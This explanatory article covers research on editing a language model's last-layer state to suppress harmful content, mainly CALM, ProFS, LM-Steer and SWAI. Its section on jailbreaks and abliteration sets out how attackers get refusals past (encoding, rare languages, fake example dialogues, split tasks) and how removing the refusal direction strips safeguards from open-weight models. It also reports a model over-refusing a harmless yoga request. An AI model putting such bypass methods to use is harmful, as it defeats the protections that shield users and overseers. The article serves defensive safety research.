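# Suppressing harmful concepts by editing a language model's last layer at inference

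## The last layer, harmful directions and jailbreaks

Last-layer editing is a way to make a language model's answers less harmful by changing the numbers it computes just before it picks each word. A language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers, and converts the last vector into a probability for every word it could write next. Whoever runs the model can remove the part of that last vector associated with harmful content before the model converts it. This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The clearest example is CALM (Concept Alignment and Latent Manipulation), a method from October 2025.

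### From a hidden state to the next token

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the token's first hidden state, which is the vector of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 768 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights typically have 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

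Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers work by addition. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the hidden state they receive:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

The final vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split the feed-forward contributions into pieces to see which tokens each piece made more likely. One piece in GPT-2 made "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" more likely. Graduate students could tie 37% of the pieces' highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 to a recognisable concept, against 16%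 for random vectors, so a good deal of what the layers add had no obvious meaning to a human reader. Still, increasing the weights of ten readable pieces cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

The hidden state that leaves the final layer is the last-layer state, *x*. Most models then apply a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and adjusts each coordinate by a learned factor. (Published formulas often leave this step out, as the ones below do.) Next comes the output head, *E*, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying *E* by *x* gives each token a score, its logit. For a token *w* with row $e_w$, the logit is the dot product $e_w \cdot x$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

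$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x)}{\sum_u \exp(e_u \cdot x)}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then either samples a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. It appends the token to the text and computes the next one in the same way. A 300-token answer therefore involves 300 last-layer states, and an editing method can act on each of them.

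### Concepts as directions

The hope that one can subtract "harmful content" from a vector rests on an older finding about word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to a 2013 result by Tomas Mikolov and co-workers. In the language models of that time, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". In symbols:

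$$\text{emb(queen)} \approx \text{emb(king)} + v_{\text{male} \to \text{female}}$$

The same arrow, added to different masculine words, lands near their feminine counterparts. An arrow like this is a concept direction.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to hidden states in general. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, with one vector for each concept that the hidden state encodes. If that were exactly right, it would be easy to delete a concept by finding its direction and subtracting the component of *h* along it. The subtraction would leave unchanged any concept whose vector is at right angles to the deleted one, but would remove part of the others.

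A concept may also need several directions. Together, *K* directions span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors one can build by adding multiples of them (for two directions, a plane). Harmful content includes bomb making, fraud, hate speech and much else, so a harmful subspace seems a more natural target than a single direction.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, has clear counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. A circle does fit in a plane, so removing that plane could still erase it, along with anything else that uses the plane. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers but accepts that directions approximate some features well.

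The weak version covers only some features. It has plenty of support, including experiments on sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. But Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because its defenders can always say that a failed feature wasn't one of the "some". They want each claim to name one feature, one model, one layer and one dataset, since such details can change the result substantially. For example, in a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when researchers labeled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead.

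The survey also distinguishes between whether a concept can be read from a hidden state and whether the model uses that concept to produce its output. Only an intervention, such as an edit, tests whether the model uses it.

The mathematical arguments for linear structure start from the softmax step, so they apply only to the last-layer state. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the model, and nobody has a settled explanation. Editing depends heavily on how nearly linear the representation is. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, a 2026 conference paper on safety edits, concludes that erasing harmful concepts without making a model less useful is feasible in linear settings but not in the general non-linear case.

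### Jailbreaks and where to intervene

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or other input that gets the model to comply anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, gives several examples. An attacker can write the request in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data, or open with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, so that the model continues the pattern. Attackers can also split a harmful task into parts that look innocent individually. Many leading models now resist most of these methods, but attackers keep finding new ones. In tests from July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of breaking a flagship model varied more than a hundredfold between companies.

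The usual defence is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Developers fine-tune on human ratings of answers, and they collect successful jailbreaks and train the model to handle them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it comes with a delay because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it.

Permanent weight editing also changes the weights, but by directly calculating which directions the model should no longer use and altering the matrices accordingly. Projection Filter for Subspaces (ProFS), CALM's main baseline, removes toxic directions this way.

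A filter is a separate program that checks the model's finished text and blocks it if it looks harmful. It doesn't change the model or affect how the model writes its answers.

Inference-time editing, which happens when a model is run rather than trained, falls somewhere between a weight edit and a filter. It changes the hidden states but not the weights, so it shapes the answer as the model generates it. The operator can switch the edit off, or change how much it removes, without retraining. The edit adds a little computation for every token. It is also a weak safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a user who runs the model at home can leave the edit out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards of open-weight models are much easier to remove than those of closed models.

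### The refusal direction and abliterated models

The best-known direction in this area is related to refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states for each set, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. Removing the direction from the hidden states at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

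Removing a direction at every layer while the model runs has exactly the same effect as editing the weights so that no layer can write along that direction. Editing the weights makes the change permanent and easy to share. Using this edit to largely disable a model's refusals is called abliteration. According to Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, it is the standard method for making the popular "uncensored" versions of open-weight models.

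Abliterated models are useful for testing safety methods because they answer harmful requests, which makes any reduction in harm easier to see. An ordinary chat model already refuses most such requests, so an added safeguard has little to improve.

However, abliteration also changes some behavior other than refusal. Arditi and colleagues found little change on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fafuła gave original and abliterated models a betting task. The originals never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference had to be a side effect. The abliterated models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Results from an abliterated model may therefore not carry over to the original.

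Later work also suggests that the "single direction" of the 2024 title is useful for controlling refusal but describes it poorly. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals but also requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Many of these directions were clearly different, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and mainly the style of refusal varied. Removing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. It ended most safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30–50% of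 the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

Refusing a request is also different from registering that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 result by Zhao and co-workers, who extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal and showed that the two work separately. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappears while the hidden states still mark the input as harmful. This is encouraging for methods that target harmful content directly, because if a jailbreak or an abliteration removes only the refusal, the hidden states may still contain a signal that an edit can use.

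### CALM

In October 2025, Ruben Belo, Claudia Soares and Marta Guimaraes proposed CALM in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*. Unlike most safety training, CALM aims to make the model's answers as harmless as possible rather than to make it refuse, partly because users often expect an answer and partly because open models are so easy to jailbreak that refusals offer little protection. In the paper's opening example, the unedited model responds to a harmful prompt with a neutral analysis, while the edited model brings in context, consequences and alternative solutions. CALM whitens the last-layer state (rescales it to remove correlations between its coordinates), deletes harmful directions, and reverses the whitening before the model computes its next-token probabilities. Belo and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Phi-3 Mini, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion, including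 abliterated versions of all but the largest Gemma. These are small open models released in 2024, well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

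## What an edit after the last layer can and cannot change

CALM edits the last-layer state after every layer has processed the request, so the edit can change which words the model writes but not the computation that came before them. The edit is equivalent to a change in the model's output head, which makes its effect on each token fairly easy to work out.

### Where the last-layer state goes

Information moves between tokens only through attention. In each layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token from the hidden states that enter that layer. The Llama code in vLLM, a program for running open models, follows this order. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, so attention in layer 32 uses the output of layer 31. The output of layer 32 goes only to the final normalisation and the output head, so no attention step uses it.

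Write $w_1, \dots, w_t$ for the text so far, *f* for the whole stack of layers and $\tilde{x}_t$ for the edited last-layer state. Leaving out the final normalisation again:

$$x_t = f(w_1, \dots, w_t), \qquad p(w_{t+1}) = \text{softmax}(E\,\tilde{x}_t)$$

The function *f* takes only tokens as input, so given the same text, the edited and unedited models compute identical hidden states at every layer, up to and including $x_t$. A monitor for harmful intent at layer 16 would give the same reading with or without the edit.

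An edit after the last layer can affect later text only by changing which token the model samples. Suppose the unedited model would begin its answer with "Sure", and the edit makes "I" more likely. If the model samples "I", it takes "I" as input at the next step and may well continue with a refusal. If it samples "Sure" anyway, the layers compute the same next state as they would have without the edit, and the next edit has to start from there.

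Small changes add up over a long answer. If an edit had an independent 1% chance of changing each token, about 95% of 300-token answers would differ from the unedited version in at least one place. After the first difference, the two texts can diverge widely.

Belo and colleagues print an example in which this seems to have happened. They gave an abliterated Llama 3 the provocation that the best way to cook a dog is to roast it on a spit. Both the edited and the unedited answer begin "A bold statement! While". The unedited answer goes on to cooking tips, and the edited one guesses that the user means a hot dog. It looks as if the edit changed how the model understood the prompt. But the hidden states were identical in the two runs until the texts parted after "While". From there, the edited run was continuing a different sentence. (If the model sampled at random, chance could also have caused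 the split.)

If the edit were made in layer 16 instead, layers 17 to 32 would process the edited state, and later tokens would attend to keys and values computed from it. The edit could therefore affect the rest of the answer even if the next token stayed the same.

Belo and colleagues hypothesize in the CALM paper that the edit will reduce the model's "capacity to encode and process the associated behaviors", and so its ability to use them when it generates text. The edit can reduce the model's ability to use these behaviors in its text, but not its capacity to process them, because no layer comes after the edit. The edited vector no longer contains the deleted directions, but the earlier layers still encode everything they did before, and they do so again for the next token.

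Because the edit comes after the last layer, it can't damage the model's processing of the prompt or remove any internal signal that the request is harmful. This may help safety, but the layers also still produce the information for a harmful answer, and the edit has to block it one token at a time.

### The edit as a new output head

Let Π be the matrix that picks out the part of the vector to remove. For CALM, this one matrix combines whitening, selecting the harmful directions and undoing the whitening. Measured from the mean μ, the edit is

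$$\tilde{x} = x - \Pi(x - \mu)$$

Suppose first that the edit comes after the final normalisation, so that the output head acts on $\tilde{x}$ directly. Multiplying by *E* gives the new logits:

$$E\tilde{x} = E(I - \Pi)\,x + E\Pi\mu$$

The first term is what the model would compute if its output head were $E(I - \Pi)$ instead of *E*. The second term doesn't contain *x*, so it adds the same number to a given token's logit at every step. An operator could calculate the new head and the second term once, store them and remove the editing code. The model would give the same answers without the small amount of extra computation per token.

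CALM's claim to leave the weights unchanged is therefore a claim about convenience, since a permanent change to a single matrix would have exactly the same effect on the output. (Abliteration, by contrast, needs a change in every layer.)

GPT-2 and many other models use one matrix as both the output head and the table of input embeddings. Overwriting it would also change the prompt's embeddings, which the original edit does not do. To avoid this, the operator would need a separate copy of the matrix for the output head.

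The equivalence also shows what happens to an individual token. Its logit changes by

$$-\,e_w \cdot \Pi(x - \mu)$$

When *K* = 1, Π can be written as $a b^\top$ for two vectors *a* and *b*, and the change becomes

$$-\,(e_w \cdot a)\,\big(b \cdot (x - \mu)\big)$$

The directions *a* and *b* are the same without whitening but generally differ with it. The first factor depends only on the token, so computing it for the whole vocabulary gives a fixed list of scores. The second factor depends only on the context and sets how strongly the list applies at this step. With *K* = 20, the edit adds up 20 fixed lists, each with its own weight.

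The edit is more flexible than a list of banned words but still quite limited. It can lower the logit of "kill" in a threat and barely change it in a sentence about stopping a computer process, if the last-layer states differ along *b*. The weight is negative in contexts on the other side of the mean, where removing the direction makes the listed tokens more likely.

### Before or after the final normalisation

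The derivation changes a little if the edit comes before the final normalisation. Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, for which *Annotated LLama*, an online guide to the model's code, gives the formula

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of coordinates, γ holds one learned factor for each of them, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The factors in γ can be absorbed into the output head, giving a matrix $E_\gamma$. The logits after the edit are then

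$$\frac{E_\gamma \tilde{x}}{r(\tilde{x})} = \frac{r(x)}{r(\tilde{x})} \cdot \frac{E_\gamma \tilde{x}}{r(x)}$$

The last fraction is the projection's effect at the vector's original scale. The factor in front of it multiplies all the logits by the same number, as a change of temperature does. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and values below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely. If the edit makes $r(\tilde{x})$ 20% smaller than $r(x)$, the temperature is effectively 0.8. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 would then give probabilities of 73%, 21% and 6% instead of 67%, 24% and 9%.

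This rescaling can't change which token is most likely, so it has no effect when a model always picks the top token, but it does affect random sampling. It also changes perplexity, the main measure in the CALM experiments, so part of a rise or fall in that measure could come from the rescaling rather than from the loss of a harmful direction. A plain projection around zero always shortens the vector, but whitening or a nonzero mean can lengthen it, which would flatten the probabilities.

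It isn't clear whether CALM edits the vector before or after the normalisation. Belo and colleagues collect their vectors from "the output of the last decoder layer", which suggests before, but they write that the edited vector goes "to the softmax", which suggests after. The two are easy to confuse because Hugging Face's library, which many researchers use to run open models, normalises the last hidden state before returning it for some models but not for others, according to its documentation. Wherever the edit happens, CALM amounts to an edited output head, with or without a temperature that varies from token to token. But anyone reproducing the results would need to know where it happens, because the vectors have different means and correlations before and after normalisation.

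### Word blacklists and LM-Steer

A simpler edit is to add a fixed vector *c* to the last-layer state, as many steering methods do in earlier layers. After the final normalisation the result is

$$E(x + c) = Ex + Ec$$

Each token's logit shifts by $e_w \cdot c$, whatever the context. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, point out that this is a soft word blacklist: it makes some words less likely everywhere and others more likely everywhere. A vector chosen to suppress "kill" would suppress it equally in a murder plot and in a computing manual. (In a middle layer the same addition isn't a blacklist, because the later layers respond to it differently in different contexts.)

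Their own method, LM-Steer, uses a linear map instead. It replaces each token's row in the output head with

$$e'_w = (I + \varepsilon W)\,e_w$$

Here *W* is a matrix that the method learns from examples, not the whitening matrix. The number ε sets the strength of the edit, and a negative ε reverses the edit. The new logit is $x \cdot e_w + \varepsilon\, x \cdot W e_w$, whose second term depends on both the context and the token. Apart from the constant term, projection is the special case in which $\varepsilon W = -\Pi^\top$. CALM and LM-Steer therefore belong to the same family, although CALM computes its matrix from the statistics of example answers and LM-Steer trains its matrix to predict text.

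Han and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy language. The goal is to change a model that always writes "AB" into one that writes "AB" and "BA" equally often. B must become more likely at the start of the text, but A must be more likely than B after a B. A fixed shift makes the same letter more likely in both places.

They also prove that, stated informally, changing a language model's style is equivalent to a linear transformation of its output embeddings. The proof assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes and produces one token at each step. The state has one part for meaning and another for the "condition", such as a polite or toxic style. If two starting states differ only in the condition, and the language model matches the hidden Markov model exactly, some matrix turns one distribution of texts into the other.

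The proof also assumes that a token's probability is the dot product itself, whereas real models apply a softmax. Han and colleagues also prove that LM-Steer can represent a shift between any two distributions over texts of limited length, but they construct the model and the matrix together, with a separate dimension for every possible partial text. Neither proof shows that a suitable matrix exists for an already trained model, so they are better read as reasons to try the method.

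Han and colleagues started from GPT-2 and trained *W* on online comments labelled for toxicity, using +ε for acceptable comments and −ε for toxic ones. *W* has about 1.6 million entries for GPT-2 large, which has 762 million weights. They took 10,000 non-toxic prompts, had the model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater whose scores run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average of each prompt's highest score, the probability of a score above 0.5, and the perplexity of the text as measured by GPT-2 large. DExperts, an earlier method, uses two helper models, one trained on acceptable text and one on toxic text, and adds the difference between their logits to the main model's logits.

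| Method | Maximum toxicity | Probability of toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 (117 million weights) | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| DExperts large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| Soft blacklist (GPT-2 large) | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.28 |
| LM-Steer (GPT-2 large) | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.26 |

LM-Steer had the lowest toxicity of the four, but the soft blacklist beat DExperts on maximum toxicity, came within 0.021 of LM-Steer, and produced text with a much lower perplexity. Most of the benefit on this task therefore didn't require an edit that depends on context. LM-Steer's linear map had a clearer advantage in the probability of toxic text, which was 8.9% against 15.4% for the blacklist.

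Human judges saw less of a difference. Four students compared 50 outputs of LM-Steer with those of other methods. They found LM-Steer less toxic than plain GPT-2 in 24.5% of comparisons and more toxic in 19%, and called the rest ties. The difference may have been small because most short continuations of harmless prompts are inoffensive even without steering.

The matrix *W* gives some idea of what the method learned. Han and colleagues split it into its strongest components and looked up the tokens each one affected most. One component matched "stupid", "Stupid", "stupidity", "dumb" and "idiots", and others matched milder or odder groups, such as "winners" and "upside". Three of the first ten or so matched only symbols and non-English tokens. So "toxicity" here mostly means insults and swearing, which an edit to the output head should handle well. Han and colleagues accept that their method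 is suited to wording and would struggle with, say, persuasive techniques that involve logical reasoning. Instructions for a crime are similarly a harder target than insults, because they can consist almost entirely of ordinary words like "mix", "heat" and "wait".

LM-Steer is now mainly of historical interest. Its largest detoxification tests used GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Llama 2 (7 billion), and it predates most of the work on refusal directions. Much of the later research applies the edit in earlier layers. Some of these methods add an average difference between two sets of prompts, some transform hidden states without changing their length, and some project out unwanted directions. CALM, a 2025 method, edits at the last layer again, but targets whole answers rather than short continuations. Other researchers edit the logits, which the model computes just after the last layer.

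### What very strong steering does

The strength of an edit matters as much as its direction. In a development test of LM-Steer, raising the strength ε from 0.001 to 0.008 lowered maximum toxicity from 0.542 to 0.306 but raised perplexity from 24.2 to 31.3. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives what happens when a steering vector *v* has a very large coefficient α.

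For an addition to the last-layer state before the final normalisation, the argument takes one line. Writing *N* for the normalisation,

$$E\,N(x + \alpha v) = E\,N\!\left(v + \frac{x}{\alpha}\right) \longrightarrow E\,N(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

The first step works because normalisation ignores a vector's length. As α grows, $x/\alpha$, the only term that depends on the prompt, approaches zero, so the model's next-token probabilities become the same whatever the user asked. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for steering in any layer. When the edit comes earlier, the later layers still respond to it, but each one normalises its input and can add only a limited amount, which becomes negligible next to αv as α grows.

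Without a normalisation after the edit, the gap between two tokens' logits grows in proportion to α, so nearly all the probability ends up on the few tokens whose rows align best with *v*. Steering too hard after the final normalisation would therefore make the model repeat one word, rather than draw words at random from a fixed distribution as it would if the edit came before.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that, in their simplified model, most tokens become more likely and then less likely as the steering strength α rises. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which suggests a useful range of moderate strengths between the peaks. The researchers checked this on eleven language models, usually steering a middle layer. At a strength of 200, steering toward "joy" left words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens.

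They also prove that weak steering makes a perfectly trained model worse at predicting text, by an amount proportional to α². Such a model already gives every token the right probability, so any change to those probabilities makes its predictions worse. Real models aren't perfectly trained, but on a million tokens of web text, every model's prediction error rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths, as the limit above implies.

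Projection removes only components already present in the state, so it has no coefficient that can grow without bound. But it has a similar limit in *K*, the number of deleted directions. If *K* equals the full dimension of the last-layer state, Π becomes the identity matrix, the edited state is always μ, and the logits are the same for every prompt. Belo and colleagues write that CALM can scale to as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions. That may be true for labelling concepts, but the edit can't remove that many and still leave logits that depend on the prompt.

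### Steering the logits directly

If the edit amounts to a change in token scores, it may not need to involve hidden states. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SWAI, that doesn't use them. SWAI requires no training and needs only the logits and a collection of labelled texts.

SWAI first counts how often each token occurs in texts with the desired label, such as "polite", and in texts with other labels. From these counts it computes a log-odds ratio, the logarithm of the token's odds in the first group divided by its odds in the second. It then divides this by its estimated statistical error, so that rare tokens don't get extreme scores by chance. The result is a fixed table with one score per token. At each step of generation, SWAI takes the model's most likely tokens and adds a constant to the logits of the few with the highest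 scores.

This is close to a soft blacklist in reverse, since it gives polite words a bonus instead of penalizing harmful ones. A filter makes the method somewhat sensitive to context by limiting the bonus to words to which the model already assigns a reasonable probability at that point in the sentence.

An and colleagues tested SWAI on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, using GPT-4o as the judge. When the larger model rewrote texts for one of three reading levels, 84.5% of outputs matched the requested level with SWAI, against 37.1% with prompting and 35.1% with DExperts. On politeness, SWAI scored 77.2%, prompting 56.7% and DExperts 68.8%, but SWAI's text had a higher perplexity than text from the other two methods. Prompting was a weak baseline because both models were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions.

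The toxicity test measured whether a text matched the requested label, and "toxic" was one of the labels. Prompting produced toxic text in 0.5% of the cases that called for it, which is a failure on this test but would be desirable in a chatbot. SWAI did so in 38.5% of those cases and DExperts in 58.3%. SWAI had slightly better overall accuracy than DExperts, 78.3% against 76.9%, but a lower F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), 0.552 against 0.585. These results show that a table of word counts can change how toxic a model's text is, including by making it more toxic. They provide little evidence of how well SWAI would make harmful answers safe.

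SWAI edits the logits, so it can change each token's score independently. An edit to the last-layer state can't do this, because a model has far more logits than numbers in that state, about 65 times as many in the smallest GPT-2. Such an edit has to move tokens with similar rows in the output matrix together. This can also be an advantage. LM-Steer's component for insults covered "stupid", "Stupid" and "stupidity" at once, while a table of token scores needs enough examples of each.

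More importantly, the methods differ in how much they can use the context. SWAI's scores are the same in every conversation, and only the list of plausible candidates varies. If "heat" is a plausible next word in both a recipe and a bomb-making guide, SWAI cannot treat the two cases differently. The last-layer state may well differ between them, and an edit such as CALM's can use that difference if the method has found the right directions.

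## Finding the harmful directions

CALM's directions limit how well its edit can respond to the context, so most of the work comes before the model answers any prompts. Belo and colleagues compute the directions once from example answers, store them as matrices, and apply the same matrices at every token.

### From example answers to directions

Belo and colleagues use three sets of examples. The first two come from 4,000 pairs in LLM-LAT, a public dataset that gives each harmful prompt one answer that complies and one that refuses or objects. The third contains ordinary answers from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and replies. The three sets total about 10,000 answers and a million tokens. If that total includes all 8,000 answers from the pairs, about 2,000 are ordinary answers.

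The method averages the last-layer states of all the tokens in each answer, which gives one vector per answer, $\bar{x}_i$, with 4,096 numbers for Llama 3. Averaging cancels much of what varies from word to word, such as whether a comma comes next, and keeps what the tokens have in common.

Whitening comes next. Write μ for the mean of all *N* vectors and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction:

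$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar{x}_i - \mu)(\bar{x}_i - \mu)^\top$$

Whitening subtracts the mean and multiplies by a matrix *W*:

$$z_i = W(\bar{x}_i - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

The whitened vectors have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Many matrices satisfy the condition on *W*, and they differ only by a rotation. The CALM paper describes a version known as ZCA whitening:

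$$\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top, \qquad W = U \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top$$

The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and Λ lists the variance along each. ZCA whitening rotates the data to line up with these directions, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, whitening shrinks them tenfold along the first and stretches them tenfold along the second.

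Belo and colleagues then take the mean of the ordinary answers, $m_0$, and delete the component along it from every harmful and harmless vector. With one whitened answer in each row of a matrix *Z*, this gives

$$Z' = Z\left(I - \frac{m_0 m_0^\top}{\lVert m_0 \rVert^2}\right)$$

The aim is to keep general features of language from obscuring the difference between harmful and harmless answers. (The published formula leaves it unclear whether $m_0$ comes from the vectors before or after whitening. Only the second option makes geometric sense, because otherwise the two sets of vectors have different coordinates.)

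The last step is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

$$Z' = A S V^\top$$

The columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors, and *S* holds one singular value for each, in decreasing order. The first column is the direction along which the answers have the largest sum of squared components. The second has the largest such sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Belo and colleagues run SVD separately on the harmful and harmless sets and keep the top *K* directions from each, with *K* between 1 and 20 in their tests. A rotation then aligns these 2*K* directions with coordinate axes, so that the edit can set the harmful coordinates to zero.

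### ProFS, the source of the recipe

Deleting a mean and then applying SVD comes from ProFS, the weight-editing method. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, start with 500 pairs of texts. One text in each pair is from Wikipedia, and the other is a toxic variant that a language model generated. They assume that in any given layer, the vectors for a pair break down as follows:

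$$x_{\text{toxic}} = a\,m + Bf + Cg + e$$
$$x_{\text{non-toxic}} = a'\,m + Cg + e'$$

Here *m* is a direction for frequent words. The columns of *B* are toxic directions, and *f* gives the amount of each in the text. *C* and *g* do the same for the context, meaning the topic, and *e* and *e′* are noise. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the context. Projecting out *m*, which Uppaal and colleagues call centring, removes the frequent words. Only the toxic part and some noise remain, so an SVD of all the differences should find the columns of *B*, or at least the subspace they span. The error grows with the noise and shrinks as the weakest toxic direction gets stronger, so more pairs usually help.

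The decomposition seems to be roughly right for GPT-2. Uppaal and colleagues multiplied each direction by the output head to see which tokens it favoured. In layer 14, the frequent-word direction favoured commas, "and" and "the", and the first two singular vectors favoured swear words and insults. But the third favoured "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and the fourth favoured "nation", "globalization" and "empire", so the context hadn't fully cancelled out. This can happen because the two texts in a pair can differ in topic. In one pair, both texts begin with "National netball associations", but one continues with a policy on investigations and the other with a cancelled tournament.

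Removing too many directions will start to delete topics. Uppaal and colleagues first estimated how many to remove with ScreeNot, a statistical procedure that separates singular values that carry signal from those that reflect noise. The estimate was usually two or three directions, and sometimes four or five. They then used cross-validation to choose two for GPT-2 medium and ten for models with 6 or 7 billion weights.

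Their main test used GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. They gave it prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored its continuations with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| ProFS with centring | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.91 | 94.89 |

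Without centring, the edit deleted the frequent-word direction too, and the model lost much of its ability to write grammatically. One continuation of "Bloody Sunday" was a meaningless code fragment repeated several times. Such text contains few insults, so the score of 9.91 looks like a success unless one checks perplexity. The model is long obsolete, but the problem could affect any method that applies SVD to vectors with a large mean.

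In CALM, deleting the ordinary mean does something different, because whitening has already subtracted the mean of the whole collection. The whitened vectors sum to zero. With 4,000 harmful, 4,000 harmless and 2,000 ordinary answers, and $m_h$ and $m_r$ for the means of the harmful answers and the refusals,

$$4000\,m_h + 4000\,m_r + 2000\,m_0 = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad m_0 = -2\,(m_h + m_r)$$

The ordinary mean now points away from everything the answers to harmful prompts have in common, such as their subject matter. Deleting it leaves $m_h$ and $m_r$ as exact opposites. So CALM's version of the step keeps the edit from affecting the difference between sensitive and everyday subjects, and focuses the search on how complying differs from refusing. This seems sensible, but Uppaal and colleagues designed the step for a different purpose, to remove frequent words.

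### What whitening changes

CALM takes whitening from research on image recognition. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes two problems that can make concept directions in an ordinary hidden layer unreliable, both of which whitening fixes. If all the vectors lie far from zero, the directions to different concepts are roughly the same. If the vectors form a long, thin cloud, two unrelated groups of vectors can both lie along its length and so appear similar.

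Chen and colleagues put their whitening step inside the network and trained the network further with it, because they doubted that a finished network would reliably keep concepts apart. CALM instead whitens the states of a finished model. Whitening is linear and reversible, so if a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless answers after whitening, an equivalent one separated them before. Whitening therefore can't separate concepts that the model has mixed together, but it can change which directions the SVD ranks first.

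To see how, let $S_h$ be the matrix of average squares and products for the harmful answers, measured from the overall mean μ. Without whitening, SVD looks for the direction *u* of length 1 with the largest $u^\top S_h u$. After whitening, it looks for the largest value of $v^\top W S_h W^\top v$. Substituting $u = W^\top v$ and leaving out the deletion of $m_0$, this amounts to finding the largest value of

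$$\lambda = \frac{u^\top S_h\, u}{u^\top \Sigma\, u}$$

The method looks for directions $u$ along which the harmful answers have a large spread relative to all the answers. These directions solve the generalised eigenvalue problem $S_h u = \lambda \Sigma u$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two spreads. Suppose sentence length has a spread of 100 in every set, while the level of practical detail has a spread of 4 among harmful answers and 2 overall. Plain SVD ranks length first because 100 is larger than 4. After whitening, the ratio is 1 for length and 2 for practical detail, so practical detail ranks first.

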